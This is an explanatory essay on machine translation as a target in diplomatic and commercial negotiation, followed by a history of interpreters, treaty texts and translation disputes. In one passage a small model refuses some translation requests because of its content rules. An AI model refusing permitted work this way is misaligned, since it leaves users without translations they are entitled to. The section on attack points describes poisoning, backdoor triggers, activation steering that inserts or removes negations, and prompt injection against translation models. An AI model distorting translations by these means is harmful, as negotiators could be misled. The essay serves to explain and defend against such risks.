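# Machine translation as a target for attack in diplomatic, military and commercial negotiation

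## What a translator can change in a negotiation

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text or speech from one language into another. Governments, armed forces and companies that share no language with the other side have long relied on human interpreters and translators, and software now does part of that work. The source text is what someone originally said or wrote, and the target text is its translation. The principal is the negotiator for whom an interpreter or translation system works. Anyone who controls the translation can determine what the other side believes it has heard.

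Suppose a government ships arms to an ally, and a neighbouring government wants the shipments to stop while inspectors examine a depot. The exporter's delegate offers, "We will suspend deliveries until the inspection is complete." The neighbour's delegate does not speak his language and receives only a translation. Small changes to that translation, shown in English in the table, would give her a different offer.

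| Change | What the neighbour's delegate receives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | "We will not suspend deliveries until the inspection is complete." | The concession becomes a refusal |
| Obligation | "We may suspend deliveries until the inspection is complete." | A promise becomes an option |
| Scope | "We will end deliveries." | A pause becomes a permanent stop |
| Tone | "Since you insist, we will suspend deliveries until your inspection is complete." | The terms stay the same and sound resentful |

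To change the scope, a forger has to alter more than the verb. "We will end deliveries until the inspection is complete" sounds odd because "end" doesn't fit with "until", so a careful forger would also delete the last clause.

Two questions follow for anyone who negotiates through a machine. How could someone produce such a distortion, and which checks would expose it?

### Why the negotiator cannot see it

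Spotting a mistranslation means comparing the original with the translation, but each delegate can read only one of them. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) notes that people who use machine translation to understand a foreign text lack the source language, while people who use it to make themselves understood lack the target language. A negotiation involves both kinds of user. The exporter's delegate knows what he said but can't tell how it was translated, and the neighbour's delegate receives a well-formed sentence in her own language that she can't check against the original.

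Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested how well 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington noticed translation errors. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. Each visitor saw four of her messages in Spanish beside English translations, two of which were wrong. For each message, they rated the translation and picked which of two photographs showed the place she meant. Some errors were merely clumsy, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one. Others read well but were misleading. In one, a message about stepping on letters in many languages became a message about writing them, which fits a wall of sticky notes better than the lettered floor she had walked across.

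In Xiao and colleagues' museum game, the 36 visitors with strong Spanish noticed errors of every kind. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but missed changes of meaning. The 63 with no Spanish noticed nothing, not even bad English that monolingual English speakers had spotted in an earlier check. Wrong translations did not make visitors significantly less confident in their choice of photograph. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people without the language relied on the output because they had no way to assess it, not because they assumed it was right. The game is a poor model of a delegation, which has more to lose and may have a linguist on call, but higher stakes alone do not enable people to check a translation from a language they don't know. Visitors who had lost points because of a bad translation did start comparing the two texts, but the comparison did not help those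 without good Spanish.

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat, found that users reacted more strongly to awkward phrasing than to wrong meaning, so they kept trusting translations that were fluent but wrong. A reader who knows only one of the two languages can still try to check a translation by translating it back into the source language (back-translation), but she then has to rely on a second translation.

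### Speech leaves less time than documents

Interpreting is the translation of speech, done either consecutively, when the speaker pauses, or simultaneously, while the speaker talks. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel et al., 2025), which reviews human practice for builders of speech software, gives the usual lag of simultaneous interpreters as two to five seconds, which leaves little room for revision. Consecutive interpreters sometimes wait fifteen minutes or more before speaking, and a common rule of thumb is that they finish in about three quarters of the speaker's time.

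Interpreters under time pressure also leave out minor content and generalise, for example by saying "electrical appliances" instead of listing three machines. The neighbour's delegate therefore has no reason for alarm when she hears a translation shorter than the exporter's sentence. If it left out the clause "until the inspection is complete", she could not tell from the pace of the meeting.

Human interpreters can limit the damage by asking the speaker what he meant, saying aloud that they are unsure of a word, and correcting an obvious slip such as "million" for "billion". Sperber and colleagues describe current speech translation systems as highly restricted in such actions. Diplomacy also has the two-interpreter rule, under which each side brings its own interpreter, who listens to the other side's interpreter as well.

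There is more time to check a translated document than translated speech. A lawyer can compare the source and target texts side by side, and the parties can declare one or more language versions legally binding, or "authentic". If "will" becomes "may" in a spoken translation, nobody can check it later unless someone recorded both languages, but in a contract anyone who reads both languages can find the change a year later. An attacker who wants the talks to collapse quickly would do better to alter speech, while one who wants an advantage in a later dispute needs to alter the document without anyone noticing before it is signed.

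### How the machines translate, and where outsiders can reach them

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on parallel data, which consists of sentences paired with their translations. The network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, then builds the target sentence one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the source and the words already written. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until the words in the example translations become probable. Where pairs are scarce, developers make synthetic ones by machine-translating text that exists in only one language. Machine-learning papers call this "back-translation", a term also used for translating a text back into its original language to check it. Whether such a system writes "will suspend" or "may suspend" depends on the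 probabilities it computes for each.

A large language model is a general text generator that translates when asked. It receives the request, any background notes and the source text as one stream, and all of them affect the translation. *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025), a survey of the field, lists this ability to adapt to context among the main improvements over earlier systems. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) measured it by testing seven models on difficult film dialogue. With a bare instruction, the translations met 36.4 percent of the criteria for successful communication. A description of the scene raised that to 40.3 percent, a structured brief to 49.0 percent, and added cultural notes to 51.3 percent. Most of the language models also beat the dedicated translation systems, which accept only the source text and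 the names of the two languages. A delegation can improve its translations by supplying a brief, but whoever writes or edits that brief can also influence them.

Outsiders can attack either kind of system at four points, the first of which is the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker adds chosen examples to this data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) treats the backdoor as a special case, in which the hidden behaviour appears only when a certain input, called the trigger, occurs. The name of the depot could be a trigger. Researchers who have tested poisoning on translation models usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted.

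The weights are another way in. Someone who can alter or replace the file that holds them needs no access to the original training.

The operator of a translation service can also change what a sentence means by altering the model's internal activity as it translates. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) did this in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, a study of how models represent negation. They took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in a "not", recorded the activity inside a model for each, and averaged the difference. Adding that difference at one layer of the network during translation inserted a negation, and subtracting it removed one. Across six open models and English source sentences, insertion worked in 87 to 99 percent of cases and removal in 77 to 95 percent. A trial counted as a success only if the output also stayed in the right language and kept the rest of the content.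 Random changes of the same kind almost never worked. The method also turned "rarely" into "often". It requires control of the running model, which a commercial service's operator has but an outsider lacks. The operator can also apply it to only one customer or one sentence.

Finally, an attacker can tamper with the input. An adversarial input is text or audio altered slightly so that an otherwise reliable model mistranslates it. In prompt injection, the attacker adds text to the material being translated, and the model follows it as an instruction. Neither method changes the model, so inspecting its weights would not reveal the attack.

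### Error, slant and attack

Most bad translations are honest errors, which nobody intends and which favour nobody in particular, but they can still do harm. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) reports 75 games of a version of the board game Diplomacy in which seven AI players negotiated, four in English and three in German, French or Arabic, with one of five fairly small translation models between the groups. The models translated "disarmament" as its opposite, "armament", 46 times. Games with more of these errors tended to have more territorial clashes and more failed orders (correlations of 0.34 and 0.32), though this does not prove that the errors caused them. The study also used quality estimation, which scores translations automatically without a correct translation for comparison, but the scores barely correlated with the errors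 (0.08).

Machine translators also make errors of tone. When a model translated twelve sales descriptions into Korean for the bargaining experiments in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), it ended four of them with a friendly line that was not in the English. A Korean speaker on the team caught the additions, which would have made only the Korean listings sound warmer.

Built-in slant is a consistent bias that a model acquires from its data or training and that affects every user alike. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, scored politeness from 0 to 1 and found that translations cluster towards the middle. The standard deviation was 0.20 in messages by Japanese writers but 0.09 in English messages translated into Japanese, and very rude and very courteous sentences nearly disappeared. Comstock, Sharma and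 Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, report that machine translation, unlike human translation, narrows a text's vocabulary, especially its words for certainty and doubt. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that text language models write from scratch contains fewer words of obligation, such as "must", than human writing. The study did not test translation, but if the same pattern occurs there, even a system that nobody has tampered with can be expected to weaken firm commitments.

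A machine translator's slant can be political. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of the user's "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour" without naming the language. The models rarely refused outright. They commonly chose a language, most often Russian when it was not English, and often gave no reason or only a vague one. The paper warns that these choices may reflect the mix of training text more than any political position. It also cites earlier work in which translations legitimised or delegitimised the same civil-society document depending on whether the source was Russian or Ukrainian. A model can also introduce slant by leaving text untranslated. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a small Llama model refused some translation requests because of its content rules.

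A deliberate attack differs in that someone has chosen the change, and usually the occasion. A single sentence seldom shows whether a change is an error, a slant or an attack. "May suspend" could be a slip, a habit of the model or sabotage. The pattern over many sentences is more informative. Errors are scattered, slant runs in the same direction for everyone, and an attack is concentrated around a particular name, topic or customer and helps somebody. The kind of change is also somewhat informative. Nguyen and colleagues found that unmodified models preserve negation almost perfectly in short sentences, so a reversal of "We will suspend deliveries" by a current model would be harder to pass off as an accident than a lost "will". The 46 cases of "armament" are a reason not to rely on that too heavily. An attacker may not need to tamper if he can steer the other side towards a model whose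 ordinary slant already suits him.

### Who would want to, and for what

The supplier of the translation system, or a government able to compel it, can access the training data, the weights and the running service. The simplest way to exploit this access is to read the drafts and private remarks that a delegation sends through the service, which reveal the delegation's positions, including any fallback it has not yet offered. Altering a translation is riskier, since one proven case could drive away the supplier's other customers.

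The counterpart, meaning the other party to the talks, has more limited access to its opponent's translation system, but this access is hard to block because the counterpart writes the documents and speaks the sentences that the system must translate. The counterpart might want a false agreement. If the neighbour's delegate reads "We will end deliveries", she may pay for a permanent stop and get only a pause. Or the counterpart might want an excuse to disown a commitment. If the translation reads "may suspend", the exporter can resume shipments mid-inspection and point to the text she accepted. Once both sides know that tampering is possible, a party can also blame the machine for a correct translation.

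A third party that wants the talks to fail could be a rival arms seller, a faction at home or another state. It would have to poison public training data or break into a translation system. But a false refusal ("We will not suspend deliveries") or a series of resentful phrases would only have to go unnoticed until one delegation walked out.

### Which changes each reader could notice

The exporter's delegate would not notice any of the four directly, because he hears only his own sentence and the reply. He would have to infer from an odd reply that something had gone wrong.

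The neighbour's delegate has only the translated text and her sense of the situation to go on. The false refusal is grammatical and refusals are common in talks, though it may seem inconsistent with a conciliatory manner. "We will end deliveries" is more than she asked for, so she might well ask the speaker to confirm it, but her question and his answer would pass through the same translator. "May suspend" looks like normal diplomatic caution. If the translation sounded resentful, she would most likely think the speaker was resentful.

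An adviser with some knowledge of the exporter's language might listen for a "not" and still miss it. In the museum results, people with some Spanish did no better on changes of meaning than people with none. A fluent reader with both texts should catch the reversal, the "may" and the missing clause, but is less certain to catch the change of tone, because two fluent readers can disagree about how grudging a sentence sounds.

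Automatic quality scores do not reliably catch changes in meaning or tone. Evaluators class a removed negation or a wrong number as a critical error, one with legal, financial or safety consequences. Yet *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of mistranslated farm-machinery manuals, cites an adversarial test in which even a strong quality estimation model missed removed negations and antonyms. Haznitrama and Oh describe an Indonesian line about not being able to change the past, which Google Translate put into Korean. A standard quality score placed the translation in its top quarter, but the translation met only 2 of 23 criteria for the conversation because a sentence that should have been warm came out cold.

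## Interpreters and whose side they are on, from the dragomans to 2025

Negotiators faced partisan and mistaken translators long before machine translation, and many of their safeguards concern the translator's loyalty. From the sixteenth century, several European states kept embassies in Istanbul, the Ottoman capital. Few of their diplomats knew enough Turkish to deal with officials directly, so they relied on dragomans, the interpreters attached to each embassy. Many dragomans were local Christians, and so subjects of the sultan with whom their employers were negotiating.

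According to Rothman's *Interpreting Dragomans*, the dragomans who served Venice spent relatively little of their time interpreting between two people in the same room. They translated letters, visited Ottoman officials at home and often represented Venice alone before the divan, the imperial council, which the bailo (Venice's resident envoy) did not customarily attend. A bailo usually stayed for two years, while a dragoman might serve for life. De Groot writes in *Dragomans' Careers* that by the late eighteenth century an embassy's "first dragoman" was the ambassador's main political adviser. An ambassador who stayed at home while his dragoman did the talking heard neither the original words nor the translation.

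### What the distrust rested on

Dragomans often had relatives working for rival embassies. De Groot reports that by about 1800 a small number of intermarried Catholic families held nearly all the important dragoman posts at the embassies in the capital. Two centuries earlier, members of the Olivieri family already worked for both France and Venice. Venice officially disapproved of these family ties because it feared spying, but they also brought it news from rival embassies. In 1641 two baili advised against dismissing even bad dragomans, because the French and the English would hire them at once. Giovanni Piron was still on the payroll as an apprentice in 1664, at the age of seventy-five, although for years he had come to the bailo's house only at Easter and Christmas. The Venetian secretary considered this an advantage, because Piron's brother worked for the English and staying away left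 Piron with fewer secrets to pass on.

The other complaint was that dragomans were timid. In 1576 the bailo Antonio Tiepolo told the Venetian Senate that they weakened his arguments, so that a pasha might refuse something he would otherwise have granted easily. He attributed this partly to the fact that they were Ottoman subjects. They had reason to be afraid. In the following century the Ottoman authorities executed two of Venice's senior dragomans, Marcantonio Borisi and Giovanni Antonio Grillo. Not every dragoman was timid. In 1573, when a provincial governor demanded a thousand gold coins as a gift from Venice, the dragoman Mateca Salvago answered that gifts of money were not customary, that there was no point in seeing the bailo about it, and that the governor "could not say what was not true".

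Rothman warns against accepting accusations of disloyalty uncritically, since people made them for their own purposes. The same caution applies to Tiepolo's report. Baili generally knew no Turkish, so they were badly placed to judge how a dragoman had put their case, and blaming a timid interpreter was a convenient way to explain a refusal. The evidence that dragomans had conflicting interests is much stronger than the evidence that they mistranslated on purpose.

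### Training their own

Several governments tried to replace the local families with young men of their own. Venice began in 1551, sending youths to live in the bailo's house as *giovani di lingua* ("language youths") for seven years or more. In France, Louis XIV's minister Colbert founded a school in 1669. BnF's *L'École des Jeunes de Langue* attributes its founding to a lack of reliable local dragomans, and *Apprendre la langue et m'instruire* mentions spying and the sale of documents. The pupils studied with the Jesuits in Paris until they were twenty, then finished their training in Istanbul. Austria had its *Sprachknaben* ("language boys"), whom *The exploration of the Orient at the early modern period* compares with other powers' trainees.

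The results were mixed. Between 1627 and 1629 Venice lost three of its Venetian-born apprentices. Two converted to Islam, and Venice exiled the third for an offence not named in the records. Others married into the local families they were meant to replace. When the Venetian citizen Paolo Vecchia married Grillo's daughter in 1644, he assured his government that he had done so only to stay and serve it. In 1660 Venice's dragomans even tried to stop work. Rothman's *Domesticating dragomans* contrasts this episode with Venice's efforts to turn them into loyal subjects. The French school admitted the sons of dragomans, so France ended up with dynasties too. Between 1793 and 1814, as one French government replaced another, many dragomans left French protection for that of another power.

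An employer whose dragoman was perfectly loyal still needed to know whether the other side's interpreter was telling the truth.

### How the two-interpreter rule works

The two-interpreter rule is based on the assumption that an interpreter has a side. By convention, each interpreter usually translates his own principal's words into the other side's language, though some delegations do the reverse. The advantage of the usual arrangement is that the interpreter who is speaking knows his principal's brief and can ask him what he meant, while the one who is listening works for the side that a distortion would hurt.

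In the arms talks, the exporter's delegate says, "We will suspend deliveries until the inspection is complete," and his interpreter translates this into the neighbour's language. The neighbour's interpreter listens to both versions. If the exporter's interpreter says "may suspend", the neighbour's interpreter can whisper to his own delegate, pass her a note or say aloud that he heard "will". Interpreters tend to deal with small slips quietly, to spare a colleague embarrassment. But a changed obligation is worth interrupting for, because otherwise the neighbour's delegate will answer an offer that nobody made. The exporter's interpreter then corrects himself or asks his delegate to repeat the sentence. When the neighbour's delegate replies, the two interpreters swap roles.

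The second interpreter provides a check only if he hears the original speech as well as the translation, and answers to the other principal. An interpreter who only reads out machine output, without listening to the speaker, doesn't provide that check.

Both interpreters take notes, which they need in consecutive interpreting to remember what the speaker said. After the meeting they use these notes to write a full account, which American diplomats call a memorandum of conversation, or to check one that a notetaker has written. Each government keeps its own record, and the two are usually in different languages. If the records differ, nobody has the authority to choose between them. The governments can exchange letters, raise the point at the next meeting, or sign a text and declare which language versions are binding. Until then each side acts on its own record. A record is still useful,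 because a government without one has little with which to challenge the other side's.

### Berchtesgaden, 1938

On 15 September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany to discuss Hitler's claim to the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. The two men talked for three hours at Hitler's house near Berchtesgaden. The only other person in the room was Paul Schmidt, the German foreign ministry's chief interpreter.

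Chamberlain met Hitler at Berchtesgaden without a British interpreter, officially to keep the talks personal. But Phillips (2018) writes in *Eighty years ago, Chamberlain's visit to Berchtesgaden starts a process* that nobody in the British party had good enough German to interpret, because too many of the Foreign Office's German speakers had doubts about appeasement. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in his memoir (e-book edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019) that he had wanted to keep out the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who would have had to attend if Chamberlain had brought an adviser.

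Henderson considered Schmidt reliable, and the quarrel that followed was over the record of the meeting, not the interpreting. The British asked for Schmidt's record, as was normal, and the Germans refused. Henderson blamed Ribbentrop and wrote that Chamberlain never received it. Hermann (2011), in *Die Verhandlungen Hitlers mit Chamberlain*, contradicts him on both points. The historian Gerhard Weinberg had already argued from diplomatic files that Hitler gave the order to withhold the record. Hermann found confirmation in the diary of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, who wrote on 19 September that Hitler did not want to hand the record over, and then that Hitler was reworking it before it went to London.

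Schmidt's original survives, so Hermann could see what was missing from the British copy. The diary shows that Hitler did the editing. He had removed his remarks about race, his readiness to risk a world war over the Sudeten Germans and his inflated figures for their casualties. He had also cut his interest in the Memel territory, on the Baltic, and his statement that only the Sudeten German area as a whole could be considered. Hermann infers from the cuts that Hitler wanted to be free to return to these subjects later, or to take the Sudetenland in stages.

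Hitler did not dare to change Chamberlain's words in the record. At one stage Chamberlain, apparently unsure whether he had understood, had summed up what Hitler had told him, so several awkward points stayed in the record as part of Chamberlain's side of the conversation. A negotiator without his own interpreter can protect himself against later editing by repeating back what he has been told. This helps less against a dishonest interpreter, who would also translate the summary.

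Meanwhile the British had to work from Chamberlain's memory. Their minute of the meeting, extracted in The National Archives' *Source 2c*, is written in the first person. In it Chamberlain tells Hitler that he has no objection in principle to separating the Sudeten Germans from the rest of Czechoslovakia. The British had no interpreter's notes to check Chamberlain's account of this major concession.

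Britain changed the arrangement for the next meeting, at Godesberg a week later. Ivone Kirkpatrick, a British diplomat, interpreted and took minutes, so the British now had a record of their own. Chamberlain's adviser Horace Wilson sat in, and Chamberlain asked for Hitler's new proposals in writing. Hermann's *Der Höhepunkt der Krise und die Münchener Konferenz* draws on Kirkpatrick's minutes, which show that Hitler's memorandum first gave the Czechs from 26 to 28 September to clear the Sudetenland, and that he agreed to alter the dates after Chamberlain and Wilson called them impossible. Having a British record did not make Hitler more reliable. At the first Godesberg session, Chamberlain reported that the British, French and Czechoslovak governments agreed to the transfer of the Sudeten territory, and Hitler replied that this was no longer any use.

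### Beijing in 1972 and Russia in 2025

President Richard Nixon chose to rely on his hosts' interpreters. When he met Mao Zedong in Beijing on 21 February 1972, Tang Wensheng of the Chinese foreign ministry interpreted for both sides. Nixon brought his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a notetaker, Winston Lord, neither of whom spoke Chinese, so the American record of Mao's remarks is a record of Tang's English translation. The Americans were better placed in the longer talks with the premier, Zhou Enlai. Ji Chaozhu, another Chinese interpreter, worked at those talks, but John Holdridge of Kissinger's staff, who knew Chinese, was in the room.

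Nixon did have an American interpreter in his party, Charles Freeman of the State Department, but he and Kissinger were keeping that department out of the most sensitive talks. Freeman recalled in an oral history that Nixon's staff asked him to interpret the president's toast at the first banquet without showing him the text. He knew that it quoted Mao's poetry and refused to improvise the lines in Chinese, so Ji interpreted the toast instead. Nixon evidently thought a leak from his own government was more likely than a distortion by the Chinese. He may have been right, since China also wanted the visit to succeed, but no American at the meeting with Mao could have detected a distortion.

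Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, took the same risk in talks about ending the war in Ukraine. On 10 May 2025 NBC News, citing an American official and two Western officials, reported that he had relied on Kremlin interpreters in his meetings with Vladimir Putin (Fenbert, 2025, *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports*). The meetings were in Moscow on 11 February and 13 March and in St Petersburg on 11 April. Witkoff does not speak Russian, and one of the Western officials pointed out that he could not follow what Putin and the interpreters said to each other. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador in Moscow, told NBC that he used to go over each meeting with his interpreter afterwards to get the memorandum exactly right, which is impossible with a Russian official.

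The White House replied that Witkoff followed all security protocols in coordination with the State Department, but it did not deny that he used the Kremlin's interpreters. The officials who criticized him were anonymous, and they objected to the risk he had taken rather than to a specific mistranslation. If Moscow later describes one of those conversations differently, Washington will have no notes from an American interpreter to check against Moscow's account.

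### The hotline: each side translates what it receives

Governments that write to each other can also leave translation to the receiving side. After messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments agreed on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct teleprinter link. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. Each government supplied the other with teleprinters for its own alphabet and translated the messages it received.

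This protects the receiver, because the sender cannot supply a misleading translation and the receiver can go back to the source text. American officials did so on 10 June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned President Lyndon Johnson that Moscow would take "necessary actions, including military" if Israel did not stop fighting. Llewellyn Thompson, an American diplomat who had served as ambassador in Moscow, checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". With a spoken message, he would have had to rely on someone's memory or notes.

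The sender gets less protection. Kosygin could not see the English version that Johnson read, and could only guess from the reply whether it was accurate. In a meeting under the two-interpreter rule, his own interpreter would have chosen the English words. The arrangement also assumes that the receiver can trust its own translators. A government that put incoming messages through software a hostile supplier could alter would lose the protection, even though it would nominally still be translating for itself.

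### What a second interpreter may miss

Two interpreters with the same training can make the same mistake. In 1594 Venice obtained two translations of a letter from Sultan Murad III about a raid by North African corsairs on a Venetian galley. One was by Girolamo Alberti, a Venetian citizen who had spent twelve years in the bailo's house. The other was by Giacomo de Nores, who had grown up as a slave in an Ottoman household and apparently didn't know of Alberti's version when he wrote his own.

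Rothman compared the two translations. The sultan's letter called the corsairs' ships "Muslim galleys", implying that they were not necessarily Turkish and that he had only limited control over them. De Nores kept the phrase. Alberti wrote "Turkish galleys", a common Venetian expression that conflated religion, ethnicity and allegiance. A colleague from the same house would probably have seen nothing wrong with it, although it affected who appeared responsible for the raid. De Nores made a different mistake, turning privileges that the letter said the sultan had granted Venice under oath into an agreement between two parties. Alberti kept closer to the original sense. Each could have corrected the other because they had learned the language in different places. The same issue arises when one translation model checks another.

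Tact is another weak point. An interpreter may tone down an insult to keep a meeting going, and the other side's interpreter may leave the softened version uncorrected for the same reason. Schmidt seems not to have softened Hitler's words. When Hitler shouted on 27 September 1938 that he would smash the Czechs, Henderson heard Schmidt draw out the "sh" of "smash" in English. A calmer translation would have given Wilson, who had brought a message from Chamberlain, a poorer idea of how close war was.

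Accurate interpreting does not help if the listener chooses to misunderstand. Wilson told Hitler that day that Britain would feel obliged to support France if France's treaty obligations brought it into hostilities with Germany. Hitler restated this as an obligation to attack Germany if France chose to attack, and he rejected Wilson's attempt to correct him. Two days earlier Ribbentrop had done something similar with a Czech broadcast. The Czech government had announced that its mobilisation did not go against the advice of the Western powers. Ribbentrop told Henderson that the Czechs were claiming to have mobilised on British and French advice, Henderson denied it, and Goebbels dismissed the broadcast as a Czech lie. Hermann thinks the misreading was probably deliberate.

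A principal can also keep his own interpreter's record from his government. The Washington Post reported in January 2019 that President Trump had taken his interpreter's notes after meeting Putin in Hamburg in 2017 and told the interpreter not to discuss the conversation with other American officials. The United States had followed the two-interpreter rule at that meeting, but its officials still lacked a full record.

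### A disputed word: mokusatsu, 1945

Sometimes the trouble starts with a word that has no safe equivalent. On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China called on Japan to surrender in the Potsdam Declaration. The Japanese cabinet, hoping that the Soviet Union would mediate, decided not to answer yet. Two days later, according to the Japanese press, the prime minister, Suzuki Kantarō, told reporters that his government would *mokusatsu* the declaration. The word, which joins the characters for "silence" and "kill", can mean anything from withholding comment to silent contempt. Domei, Japan's own news agency, used "ignore" in English, and American newspapers reported a rejection. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, President Harry Truman said that Japan's leaders had promptly rejected the ultimatum.

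Kazuo Kawai, who had edited an English-language newspaper in wartime Tokyo, argued in *Mokusatsu, Japan's Response to the Potsdam Declaration* (1950) that the government had meant only to withhold comment. Popular accounts went further and blamed the translation for the atomic bomb, but a milder one would probably not have saved Hiroshima. Suzuki reportedly also dismissed the declaration as of no great value and promised to fight on, which sounds more like contempt than reserve. The American order to use the bomb dates from 25 July, the day before the declaration. The Allies also warned in the declaration that they would "brook no delay", so they might well have taken "no comment" as a refusal too. "Ignore" was a defensible translation, though perhaps a little harsher than the cabinet intended.

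An interpreter in the room could have asked Suzuki which sense he meant, but he might not have wanted to answer. The army was pressing him to denounce the declaration, while his foreign minister wanted to keep talks possible, so an ambiguous word may have suited him.

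## Treaties and contracts in two languages, from 1689 to 2026

Suzuki made his remark in Japanese, and everyone abroad depended on a translation. But the parties to a written agreement can settle the wording in both languages before they sign, and declare which versions are authentic, meaning legally binding.

### Nerchinsk, Waitangi and Wuchale

In 1689 Russia and the Qing empire, which had been fighting over the Amur valley, negotiated a border at Nerchinsk in eastern Siberia. They worked largely in Latin. The Qing delegation brought two Jesuits, Jean-François Gerbillon and Tomás Pereira, and the Russian envoy, Fyodor Golovin, had a Polish interpreter, Andrei Belobotsky. Both delegations signed and sealed the treaty in Latin, and there were also Russian and Manchu versions.

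The versions don't match exactly. The Latin text called for the terms to be inscribed on stones along the frontier as a permanent monument. In the Russian text, the envoys left it to the emperor whether to put up any markers. This difference didn't lead to war, and the border largely held until the 1850s, when Russia took advantage of Qing weakness to move it. Latin was neither empire's language, but it worked as a common text only because each delegation had somebody who could read it.

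Māori chiefs and the British envoy William Hobson signed the Treaty of Waitangi in New Zealand on 6 February 1840. The missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated Hobson's English draft in a single night, and Williams also interpreted at the meeting. In the English text, the chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty", but in the Māori text they gave up *kawanatanga*, or "governorship", a word coined from the Māori form of "governor". The English text guaranteed them "undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries, while the Māori text guaranteed them *tino rangatiratanga*, full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and treasures. Williams could have used a stronger word for what the chiefs were ceding, *mana* (authority), which had been part of the phrase for sovereign power in the Māori text of a declaration of independence five years earlier. Historians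 still disagree about whether he was in a hurry or chose a word that the chiefs would accept.

More than 500 chiefs signed, nearly all of them on copies in Māori. Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country that May. Wars over land and authority followed between 1845 and 1872, and in 1877 the chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity". Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 and gave it the job of deciding questions raised by the differences between the two texts. In 2014 the tribunal found that the chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. The government answered that the Crown's sovereignty was not in question.

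Menelik II of Ethiopia signed a treaty of friendship and trade with Italy at Wuchale in May 1889. In the Italian version of Article 17, he "consents" to use the Italian government for all his dealings with other powers, while in the Amharic version he could use it if he wished. Yet Article 19 declared that the two versions agreed perfectly and had equal force. Italy announced to the European powers that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Menelik discovered the problem in 1890, when Queen Victoria replied that her government would have to communicate with him through Italy.

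The historian Sven Rubenson argued in 1964 that the Italian negotiator, Pietro Antonelli, had deceived Menelik. The Italian historian Carlo Giglio disputed this. Menelik had read his own version correctly, and he learned what the Italian version said only because a third government acted on it. He renounced the treaty in 1893 and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in March 1896. Italy agreed to annul the treaty that October.

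### The rules since 1969

States adopted common rules for such cases in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Under Article 10, negotiators authenticate a text, or fix it as final, by whatever procedure they have agreed on, or by signing or initialling it if they have agreed on none. Any other translation, even one that looks official, counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree.

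Article 33 covers treaties with more than one authentic text. All the texts have equal authority unless the parties have chosen one to prevail, and the terms are presumed to mean the same in each. Suppose the exporter and its neighbour turn their arms deal into a treaty, with "will suspend deliveries" in one language and "may suspend" in the other. A court would presume that both texts express one promise and interpret them under Articles 31 and 32, using the ordinary meaning of the words, their context, the treaty's purpose and, if necessary, the records of the negotiations. If the difference remained, the court would have to adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose. Here that is probably "will", because a treaty to stop shipments during an inspection achieves little if the exporter may carry on shipping. The same test would probably have favoured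 Menelik, since a treaty of friendship and trade can achieve its purpose without one party giving up control of its foreign policy.

Because both versions are presumed to have the same meaning, a government can work from the one in its own language without checking the other each time. A planted difference could therefore go unnoticed until the two governments act on it.

Article 79 covers mistakes found after authentication, including mismatches between language versions. The parties can correct a mistake only if they agree that there is one. They can initial the correction, exchange documents that set it out or sign a new text, and the correction normally applies from the beginning. Where a depositary (the state or organisation that keeps the original) proposes the correction, silence until the deadline counts as agreement, but a party that gains from the mistake can object.

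Deliberate tampering falls under other articles. Article 49 lets a state contest its consent if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud. That would cover a counterpart who falsified a translation, but not a software supplier or a third government acting on its own. In those cases, the victim would have to rely on Article 48, which covers a mistaken belief about a fact or situation essential to its consent. A mistake only in the wording falls under Article 79 instead, where the other side can object.

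### LaGrand: whether "ought" means "must"

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, applied the reconciliation test in *LaGrand* (Germany v. United States, 2001). Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a killing during a bank robbery, without telling them of their right to contact their consulate. Arizona had already executed Karl when Germany sued. On 3 March 1999 the court issued an order that the United States should do everything it could to prevent Walter's execution until the case was over. Arizona executed him the same day.

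Germany argued that the United States had broken a binding order. Whether such orders bind depended on Article 41 of the court's Statute, which allows the court to "indicate" provisional measures. The English text has "ought to be taken" for these measures and, in the article's next paragraph, "measures suggested". The United States argued that drafters who wanted binding orders would have written "order" and "must" or "shall". The French text has *doivent être prises*, "must be taken", where the English has "ought to be taken".

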